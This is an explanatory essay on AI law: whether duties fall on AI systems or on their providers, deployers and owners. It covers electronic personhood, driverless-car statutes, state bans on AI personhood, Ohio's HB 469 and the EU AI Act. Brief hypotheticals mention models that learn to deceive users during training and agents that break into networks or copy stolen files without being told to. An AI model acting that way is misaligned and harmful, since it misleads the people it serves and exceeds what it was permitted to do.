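# Whether AI Laws Place Duties on AI Systems or on the Organisations Behind Them

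## What does it mean to place a duty on a machine or on an organisation?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define both technology, with terms such as "AI system" or "frontier model" (one of the most capable models of its time), and people and organisations, with terms such as "provider", "deployer" and "developer". The duties almost always fall on a person or a company, although many provisions list requirements for the technology and can easily read like orders to a machine. Facts about the machine often trigger a duty, and they are often also what the duty regulates, such as how accurate, secure or well documented the machine has to be.

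### The four parts of a provision

A legal duty with a penalty behind it has four parts, which may be spread over several articles of a law. The trigger is what makes the duty apply, such as the amount of computing used to build a model, a use such as hiring, or a company's revenue. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must do something or refrain from it. The regulated object is what must meet the standard, which may be a system, a model or a company's way of working. The fourth part is what the sanction acts on, such as a company's money, a person's liberty or a product's place on the market.

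These parts are worth keeping separate because writers on AI policy use the same words for different ones. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the "targets" of regulation are businesses and other organisations. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, use "regulatory target" for a technology, and argue that general-purpose AI makes a poor one. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, uses "regulatory objects" for two separate activities, the domestic application of AI and the development of more capable AI at the frontier. Naming a law's target or object may therefore leave unclear who must obey it.

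Three invented rules illustrate the parts. None contains a penalty, so the last row gives what a separate penalty clause would most naturally apply to.

| | "Systems shall be accurate" | "Providers shall ensure systems are accurate" | "Companies spending over a set sum shall manage risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | There is a system | A provider has a system | The company's spending |
| Duty-holder | Nobody yet | The provider | The company |
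| Regulated object | The system | The system | The company's risk management |
| Sanction acts on | Unclear | The provider's money, or the system's place on the market | The company's money or its freedom to carry on |

The first rule sets a standard without naming anyone who must meet it. If a hospital's diagnostic system gets a third of its cases wrong, a court cannot tell from the rule whether to summon the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the product or the hospital that put it into use. The rule is incomplete until another clause names someone, for instance "the provider shall ensure that its systems meet these requirements". Together, the two clauses amount to the second rule. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and similarly concluded that companies can divide responsibilities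 by contract as they like, so long as "some identifiable entity" bears each obligation.

Under the second rule the provider has to act, but the system's performance decides whether it has complied. Read strictly, a careless provider with an accurate system is safe and a careful one with an inaccurate system is not. (A drafter could soften this by asking only for reasonable efforts, which would move part of the standard from the system to the provider's conduct.)

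The third rule does not depend on any property of a machine, so a company could obey it and still sell an inaccurate system, or break it while all its models worked perfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording for a trigger of this kind, which would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 computing operations would trigger duties covering the company's activities as a whole, including its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by staff.

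A trigger or standard is artifact-centred if it depends on the properties of a system or model, and actor-centred if it depends on the role, size or conduct of a person or organisation. These labels apply to the parts of a rule rather than to whole laws because one rule can combine both kinds. The hybrid, for example, has an artifact-centred trigger and an actor-centred standard. The second invented rule is closer to the reverse, since it binds people or organisations because of their role, but their compliance depends on how a machine performs.

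### Why the duty-holder is a person or a company

The gap in the first rule comes from legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and the law also grants it to companies, so a company can own property, sign contracts, sue, and pay a fine out of its own funds. Legal personality doesn't depend on having a mind or a body, so a legislature could in principle extend it to software. Without it, a system has no money of its own for a court to take. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Mapping AI Policy* that ordinary enforcement needs identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction whom a court can force to pay damages or serve sentences. They list autonomous AI systems, along with foreign adversaries and anonymous wrongdoers, among the actors that such enforcement can hardly reach.

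A sanction can still act on a machine that has no legal personality. Police can impound a car without making it a defendant, and an order to withdraw an AI system works in the same way. The company must take the system offline, and if the system keeps running, the company has disobeyed the order.

### Models, systems and agents

"The machine" can mean a model or a system. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

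The paper then applies this definition to the components of a chatbot. The weights belong to the model, as does a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches to a finished model. The standing instructions that an app developer writes (the "system prompt") fall outside the model, as do the database that the chatbot searches and the setting that controls how random its answers are. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to classify, because the definition includes some trained filters in the model, while elsewhere the paper treats filters as part of the system. Companies' own labels are little help. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the level of the product.

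An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and acting with limited human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classes agents as systems, not models, as do Sun and colleagues. Whether a system is independent enough to count as an agent is a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, requires an agent to have autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality. Its practical criteria included the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and permission to change things on a computer as well as read them.

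Engineers call the software around a model its scaffold or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent at a given time by its model's parameters and its scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as scheduling or safety constraints. The model keeps no record of its own between requests, so the scaffold has to provide continuity, and the agent's behaviour depends on the parameters and scaffold together.

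The scaffold, or harness, around a model can greatly affect what the model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At medium effort the gap was wider, 38.6% against 98.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Puzzle scores don't measure danger, but a regulator assessing what a model can do can get very different answers depending on the harness,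 and the company that chose the harness may not be the one that trained the model.

That division of labour is normal. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a model it rents from one firm, adds a payment tool from a second, and licenses the result to a hotel chain. A law could attach one duty to the model, another to the agent and a third to the hotel chain's use of it, and a different company would be responsible for each. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the payment tool is part of the system at all.

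One company can also fill several roles. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and Google appears in at least four of them, as cloud provider, data supplier (through YouTube), model developer and deployer. Laws therefore tend to define roles, as the EU's AI Act does with "provider" and "deployer", instead of sorting companies into fixed types.

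### Rules aimed at models, at uses and at companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort proposals for regulating frontier AI by whether they target models, uses or companies. A rule for models might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, however it is later used. A rule for uses might cover the screening of job applicants with AI, whichever model is used. A rule for companies, which they call entity-based regulation, picks out firms by features such as research spending and covers their activities as a whole. One firm could fall under all three if it trained a large model, used it to screen its own applicants and spent enough on research. The firm would be the duty-holder each time, but the trigger and usually the regulated object would change.

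Wang and colleagues would mostly regulate the uses of AI and their consequences. The same general-purpose model can help a bank with lending decisions, write a children's story and produce computer code, and these uses raise different worries. Their common features are technical, such as the model's size and the computing behind it, so a rule for the model itself can be based on little else. Wang and colleagues would accept rules triggered by technical features only where a rule about uses is impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harms.

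Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some risks arise during training. People using a model that has learned to deceive them are badly placed to notice, so a duty on them would achieve little. Each side seems right about its own examples, because discrimination in hiring is visible where the hiring happens, while deception learned in training is not visible where the model is used. The two sides disagree largely about which harms the law should prepare for.

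### What turns on the choice

Wang and colleagues point out that a compute threshold can leave out misinformation bots, which need little computing, and cover harmless climate models, which need a lot. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Ball, adds that "the model" may stop being a single identifiable thing if developers adopt continual learning, where the weights keep changing after release. A spending threshold avoids both problems but misses a small firm with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies may not be enough if models well behind the frontier gain dangerous capabilities.

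Companies can also evade each kind of rule in a different way. If a rule relies on a technical definition, they can switch to a technique it doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may carry comparable or even greater risks. If a rule relies on a company threshold, a developer could split its research budget among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have more experience with this kind of evasion. Courts can look behind a shell company to its owners, and banking regulators have tests for firms under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such manoeuvres to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

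The evidence needed to enforce a duty depends on whether the duty concerns a system or an organisation. Enforcing "providers shall ensure systems are accurate" requires measuring a system. That is manageable when the system has one task, but Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a general-purpose model predict little about how it will perform once another firm has adapted it. To enforce "companies shall manage risk", an inspector needs documents and access to staff. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it is fairly easy to check whether a company submitted a model for review, but much harder to check whether its internal safety practices match its public promises.

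Agents make the evidence worse in both respects. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harm can arise from a long series of steps spread across developers, platforms and deployers, and that no audit of the separate components can reconstruct that series. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that agents widen the existing gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know about one another's work. Outsiders know even less, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

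Remedies also differ, even when the duty-holder is always a person or a company. Sun and colleagues collect three cases. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers blamed the language model, which came from another company, but the court looked at their system prompts, safety settings and design. The penalty therefore applied to the people who had built the system and not to the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT as a service, although part of its complaint concerned personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures and user rights, and did not say publicly whether it had removed the data. When Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, settled a privacy suit in the United States, the terms limited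 who could have access to its database of faces, but the company could still sell its recognition algorithm without the database.

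## Has any law made the machine itself answerable?

No legislature appears to have made an AI system pay a fine or compensate a victim from its own funds. The European Parliament raised this idea in 2017, when it suggested that some robots might one day become "electronic persons", but it never became law. Several American states name a car's driving system as its driver, although people and companies still bear the consequences. More recently, some states have passed statutes denying that AI is a legal person, including Tennessee, which also names the driving system as the driver.

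### Electronic persons

The phrase comes from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. The request was not binding, but the Commission had to give reasons if it refused, as the law firm Dentons explained at the time.

The Parliament was mainly worried about compensation. Under existing law, a victim could recover from a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, or from the producer of a product with a provable defect. Suppose a delivery robot that works exactly as designed learns from experience to cut across a playground, and injures a child. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen this and no defect explains it. The Parliament feared that in such cases the victim could not identify anyone who had to pay under the ordinary rules.

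The resolution listed six options for the Commission to study. Most dealt with compensation: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for manufacturers or owners who paid into the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to create, "in the long run", a status of electronic person for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. In the same resolution, the Parliament held that for the present a human must be responsible, and that the trainer's share of responsibility should grow with the length of the robot's training.

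According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter in March 2018 asking the Commission not to create legal personhood for robots. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 expert signatories, and UP Magazine counted 220. They complained that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots and that the Parliament had only "a superficial understanding" of robots' capacity to learn, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also argued that personhood for robots could conflict with human rights law, and that companies were a poor precedent because human beings represent and direct them.

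A statute could require a human representative for each robot, which weakens the argument about companies. Money is a harder problem, because an electronic person would own only what somebody had given it. A manufacturer could put a small sum into the robot and leave victims to sue the robot. The usual solution is to make the AI carry insurance or a bond, but Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, replies that nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do, and so how much cover is enough. Courts could in theory hold the developer of an underfunded AI liable, but Kalantry notes that they seldom do the same to the owners of companies. If the insurance is adequate, personhood seems to add little, because the Parliament's own first option, compulsory insurance taken out by producers or owners, would pay the victim without it.

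The European Commission never proposed legal personality for AI systems. In 2019 its expert group on liability and new technologies found no need to give autonomous systems that status, because existing persons and bodies could answer for the harm. The European Parliament changed course in October 2020, stating in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. UNESCO also rejected legal personality for AI systems in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

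### When the driving system is the driver

Road traffic law is a practical test of the idea because many of its rules address a driver. If a car has no human driver, a rule against running a red light still sets a standard, but it may no longer bind anyone. Legislatures have dealt with this problem in different ways.

Under Michigan's general rule, given in Justia's *2020 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2020), an engaged driving system that needs no human operator counts as the driver for deciding whether the car obeyed traffic law. The US road safety agency had told Google in 2016 that a driving system could count as the "driver" under some federal vehicle standards, and Miller Canfield's *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation* describes the state's law as a broad extension of that concept. Under the Michigan rule, the system also "satisfies electronically" every physical act that the law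 requires of a driver. This provision suggests that the legislature wanted to make driverless cars lawful at least as much as it wanted to hold anyone to account.

For the on-demand fleets that manufacturers may run, a section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* repeats that the system is the driver, but requires the manufacturer to insure every vehicle and assume liability for each incident in which the system is at fault. Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* pointed out that an earlier definition of "operate" includes causing an automated vehicle to move by switching on its technology. The human who presses the button might therefore be an operator too. Legal News' *Michigan has work to do to makes its auto laws* calls this a complete contradiction.

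Tennessee went further. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 151* (2017) wrote an engaged automated driving system into the traffic code's definition of "person", beside humans, firms and corporations. The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* asked the obvious question, which was who would pay if such a person killed someone. (It also supposed that Tesla's Autopilot would qualify, which the act's requirement of driving "without any supervision by a human operator" seems to rule out.)

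The rest of the act almost never makes the system itself responsible. After a crash, the owner or someone acting for the owner must contact the police, and the owner must complete the written reports. The accompanying adult, and expressly not the driving system, is responsible for a child's seat belt. Product liability and common law continue to govern accidents. The system does count as the driver in deciding whether the owner is liable and whether anyone broke a traffic law, if it was operated reasonably and according to the manufacturer's instructions. This seems mostly to help the owner, who can argue that the system was driving. The act has no fine, suspension or other penalty designed for the system itself.

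Arizona also treats an engaged system as the driver, but under a 2018 executive order police could send the citation to whoever was testing or operating the car. Texas's 2017 statute instead made the owner of the driving system the operator under traffic law, whether or not that owner was in the car. An Alabama bill, the Alabama Legislature's *Reported Substitute for SB226* (2024), would have given that role to the owner of the vehicle when there was no human driver, and required that owner to be able to cover at least $1 million per accident. The vehicle and the driving system have different owners if, for example, a taxi company buys cars from one firm and licenses the driving software from another. Under a model law for US states, a company volunteers for the role before its cars go on the road. *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) explains that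 an "automated-driving provider" is a person who makes a declaration to the state agency.

California shows what can happen without such a rule. In 2023 NBC Bay Area reported on a memo in which San Francisco's police chief told officers they could not cite a car in driverless mode for a moving violation. Officers could still issue parking tickets, which do not depend on finding a driver. In September 2025 police in nearby San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn. The department said its citation books had no box for "robot", and officers could do little except contact the company.

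The state had by then passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026. An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department controls the permits that manufacturers need, and losing one would hurt a company with a large fleet far more than a traffic fine would.

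Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company takes general responsibility for whether it continues to drive safely and legally. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must be of good repute and have sound finances. Regulators can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

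California's notice follows a single violation, while the British duty is continuous. Both are directed at a company that can change the software in every car it runs, so neither law has to treat the software as a driver.

### Statutes that deny AI personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first state to bar personhood for AI, in a statute that also covers animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's list includes plants, weather and atmospheric gases, which shows how much a separate dispute over legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature influenced these laws. All three states left the legal personhood of companies unchanged.

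Kalantry asked the sponsors for their reasons. Tammy Nichols of Idaho mentioned individual accountability, but also natural rights that come from "the Creator—not algorithms". Representative Brooks of Utah had told the legislature that "a person is a person, and a tree is not." Kalantry finds this inconsistent, because a corporation is not a human being either, and argues that legislatures should instead ask whether personhood would serve the interests of the entity or of society. Kalantry also opposes personhood for current AI under that test, because it would shield developers from the people they harm.

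The Oklahoma sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, had the same concern about shielding. He told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". To the same end, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, in a statute that does not address personhood.

Tennessee joined the group on 28 April 2026, when its bill became law, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors had pointed to robots appointed as chief executives and to chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). A Senate amendment, recorded in LegiList's *SB 837*, reduced the bill to one rule: the word "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software,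 hardware or any type of machine. The first draft had also defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species.

That rule is hard to reconcile with the 2017 act, in which an engaged driving system was a "person". A court might follow the later definition or the more specific one. If it follows the later one, traffic offences that begin "no person shall" could again apply to no one when no human is driving. But the provision naming the engaged system as driver or operator does not rely on the word "person", and Counsel Stack's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2026) still lists it as part of the code.

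Other states have not got as far. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending that spring in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would confirm that AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's statute in court, arguing that the statute breaches the separation of powers.

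### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, would deny AI a legal status and also tries to specify who is answerable instead. It remains a bill. Trau, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), thought in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the December deadline. Bills that fail to pass lapse at the end of the two-year session.

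The bill opens with broad definitions. "AI" includes any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as problem solving, even through "rules-based logic", which could cover a decades-old chess program. An "owner" is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" a system. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that the system's creators did not specifically program. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, that the term never appears again.

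The bill then declares AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of Ohio law, and no system may have any form of legal personhood or "be considered to possess consciousness". A system cannot marry a human or another system. It cannot serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment is void. It cannot own property, and whatever it generates or manages belongs to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". In practice those may be three different companies, and the bill does not specify which one is the owner. A later clause adds that an AI system cannot bear liability, and that any attempt to hold it liable is void.

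The liability clauses place responsibility for harm first on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether the system was used properly or misused. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not merely because a user misused the product. The definition of "owner" blurs this division because it includes anyone who creates a system. The travel company in the earlier example built a booking agent and licensed it to a hotel chain. It would answer only for defects as a developer, but it is also an owner because it created the agent, and it might answer for any harm if a court thought it had "directed" the agent.

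The standard of fault is also unclear. The main clause makes all harm the owner's or user's responsibility, which reads like strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). The next clause requires owners to properly oversee systems that could affect welfare, property or public safety, and failure to do so "may constitute negligence". If the owner were already strictly liable, a victim would rarely need to prove negligence.

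Other clauses require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety mechanisms, and owners or developers to notify "the relevant authorities" of incidents involving serious injury, death or major property damage. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" is not enough by itself to excuse them. A parent company is protected unless the victim shows that it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary, used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the AI decisions while using layers of companies to shield itself. The bill names no regulator and sets no fine, so the main risk for a developer that neglected safety would be a lawsuit, which the victim would have to bring.

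Rost objects to the denials, in Ohio and elsewhere. Rost argues that legislatures can safely write scientific findings into law where experts agree, as with the definition of death, but experts do not agree about machine consciousness. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But the essay cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost also objects that none of the statutes distinguishes today's systems from later ones or provides for scientific review. The essay proposes that such statutes expire after ten years, or that review be compulsory if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

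A legislature can repeal its own statutes, so the essay goes too far in saying that such laws close the question permanently. But legislatures are often slow to revisit a settled law, and adding an expiry date would have few drawbacks. Ohio's drafters could also remove the bill's declaration about sentience and keep its liability clauses, which would leave victims no worse off. The rule that owners and developers must answer for harm does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees are conscious.

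### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter expect AI agents to match human experts at computer-based work, and therefore to be as capable of committing fraud or breaking into a network. They propose that, in high-stakes settings and above all in government, developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. To this end, the law would place duties directly on the agents. An agent could be bound by the law against hacking, for example, without being given rights such as owning property, suing or voting.

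In its 2017 resolution, the Parliament had dismissed a similar idea. It held that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could only address designers, producers and operators, because the laws could not be converted into machine code. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer that this conversion is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

An agent could sometimes breach a duty by its act alone, as when a car runs a red light. Many crimes also require intent or knowledge, and there is no settled way to find either in a machine. A court might infer them from what the agent did, what information it had and any record of its reasoning, much as it infers a human defendant's intent from conduct. This would work better for an agent that copied stolen files after noting that they were stolen than for one that left no record.

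Penalising the agent is harder because it has neither money nor liberty to lose. A court could order its operator to shut it down or retrain it, but the operator would bear the cost, and whether the threat influenced the agent would depend on how developers had trained it. The proposal therefore relies less on punishing agents than on getting companies to build them to obey the law, for instance by requiring proof that an agent was built this way before a government agency deploys it. In that case the agent has a duty on paper, but a company is judged by the agent's conduct and suffers the penalty, which is close to a rule that "providers shall ensure that their agents obey the law".

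The direct duty could still make a difference where no human did anything wrong. An employer's liability for an employee usually depends on a wrong by the employee. If an AI agent breaks into a competitor's network, and nobody told it to or could have expected it, the victim has no wrong on which to base that kind of claim, because the agent owed no duty. If the agent did owe a duty, the break-in would be a wrong that the law could attribute to the company. The British act on automated vehicles achieves much the same result more simply. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence had a human been driving, and the regulator can then act against the company behind it. A law on AI agents could use similar wording without placing a duty on the agent.

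## Where does the EU AI Act put its obligations?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its obligations on companies, public bodies and individuals, never on AI systems. Many of its central articles are still worded as requirements for the system, because the Act follows the drafting of EU product-safety law. For example, Article 14 describes what a high-risk system must allow its human overseers to do, and Article 16 makes the system's provider responsible for meeting that requirement.

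The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a class of "high-risk" uses that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. High-risk systems have to meet detailed requirements. The duties for chatbots and image generators are mostly about disclosure, and there are almost no duties for most other systems. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series have separate rules, which depend on a model's capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

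The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed the duties that companies in the same supply chain have to one another.

### The definitions

Article 3 now has 70 definitions, and seven of them largely determine who has which obligations. The table uses shortened wording from the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*.

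| Term | Meaning | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings | Whether most of the Act applies at all |
| General-purpose AI model | A model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems | Whether the separate rules for models apply |
| Provider | Whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name | Who owes most of the duties |
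| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in personal non-professional activity | Who answers for how an organisation uses the system |
| Operator | Any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor | Whom the authorities can act against |
| Intended purpose | The use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents | Which risk class a system belongs to |
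| Placing on the market | The first commercial supply of a system or model in the EU, paid or free | When most of a provider's duties start to matter |

The full definition of "AI system" adds that a system "may" adapt after release, so software that never changes once sold can still qualify. The definition contains nothing about the company behind the system.

"Provider" and "deployer" describe what an organisation does with a particular system. A one-person business and a multinational are both providers if each sells a CV-sorting tool under its own name, although smaller firms get some relief, such as simpler technical documentation. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is a provider even if it never sells the system, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. The bank is also the deployer once its staff use the system. A model cannot be put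 into service, so its developer becomes the model's provider by placing it on the market. Article 2, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts most research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or a system is put into service.

The AI Act uses "operator" as a collective name for the whole supply chain, in which *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor. The word can mislead, because in American traffic law it means whoever runs the car. The collective name is mostly useful for enforcement, since the article on penalties can cover infringements "by operators" without listing every role again.

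Providers have considerable influence over their own obligations because they specify a system's "intended purpose". A firm could sell a program as a writing aid without it being high-risk, but selling it as a tool for ranking job applicants would make it high-risk. The definition of intended purpose also covers promotional and sales material, so a firm can't avoid high-risk obligations by writing "not for recruitment" in the manual while its sales staff demonstrate the product to recruiters. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to one of the listed high-risk areas. It then has to document that assessment, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request.

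Wang and colleagues would prefer to regulate uses, which the high-risk rules partly do. But the heaviest duties fall on the company that declares a system's use, which is often not the company that uses the system.

Article 3 does not define "AI model" on its own, although the Act has different rules for models and systems. The missing definition matters little for an ordinary system, because the provider is responsible for all of it, but it could matter a great deal when one company supplies the model and another supplies the software around it.

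### Human oversight from end to end

Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the EU AI Act, the tool is a high-risk system, the firm is its provider and the supermarket chain is its deployer. Their duties on human oversight come from at least four of the Act's articles.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory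 text, adds that where appropriate a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

Article 8 repeats that high-risk systems shall comply with the requirements, taking account of their intended purpose and the state of the art, but it assigns no one the general duty to ensure that they do. It names providers only for products that other EU safety laws also cover. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, gives providers the general duty. The first of its twelve duties is that they shall "ensure that their high-risk AI systems are compliant".

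Up to this point the Act works like the invented rule that "providers shall ensure systems are accurate". The rest of Article 16 mostly concerns the provider's own conduct. The software firm must run a quality management system, keep documents and logs, register the tool, correct faults, and show that the tool complies if an authority makes a reasoned request. A firm whose tool is easy to oversee would still break the law if it did not keep the required documents.

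Article 26 sets out the supermarket's obligations, which regulate how it staffs and supervises its recruitment. The supermarket must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support those people, and monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

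This division works well when one side is clearly at fault. If the tool gives recruiters no way to restore a rejected applicant, the software firm has probably breached Article 16. If the tool has that function but the supermarket gives thousands of applications a day to one untrained recruiter, the supermarket has probably breached Article 26. The case is harder if the software firm's manual instructs customers to review every rejection by hand, which no customer can afford to do. Article 14 allows the provider to rely on measures that are "appropriate" for the deployer to implement, but it doesn't specify how much staff time a provider may assume, so each company could blame the other with some justification.

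The recruiter who monitors the tool seems to have no obligations under the Act, because a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, and the recruiter uses it under the employer's.

A rule about conduct can be awkward to write as a requirement for a machine. One paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Only the deployer can find the second person, yet the rule is among the requirements that the provider must ensure the system meets.

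Some deployers have extra obligations that depend partly on what kind of organisation they are. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Under Article 27, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most of the listed high-risk systems. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. Two organisations could therefore use identical software and only one of them would have to do the assessment.

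### The product-safety tradition

The EU has regulated many goods in this way since the 1980s. A law on toys or lifts sets general safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its product against them, declares that it conforms and adds the CE marking found on most phone chargers. The manufacturer can then sell the product in every member state. Authorities mostly check goods after they go on sale.

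In the AI Act, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. The software firm in the example would carry out its own conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The CE marking on a CV-sorting tool therefore means that the provider has declared the tool compliant, not that any authority has inspected it.

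For AI inside regulated products, such as a surgical robot, the product's safety law determines which assessment procedure applies, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. The 2026 amendments make clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to hire an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer can rely on official standards instead if the product law allows it and if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

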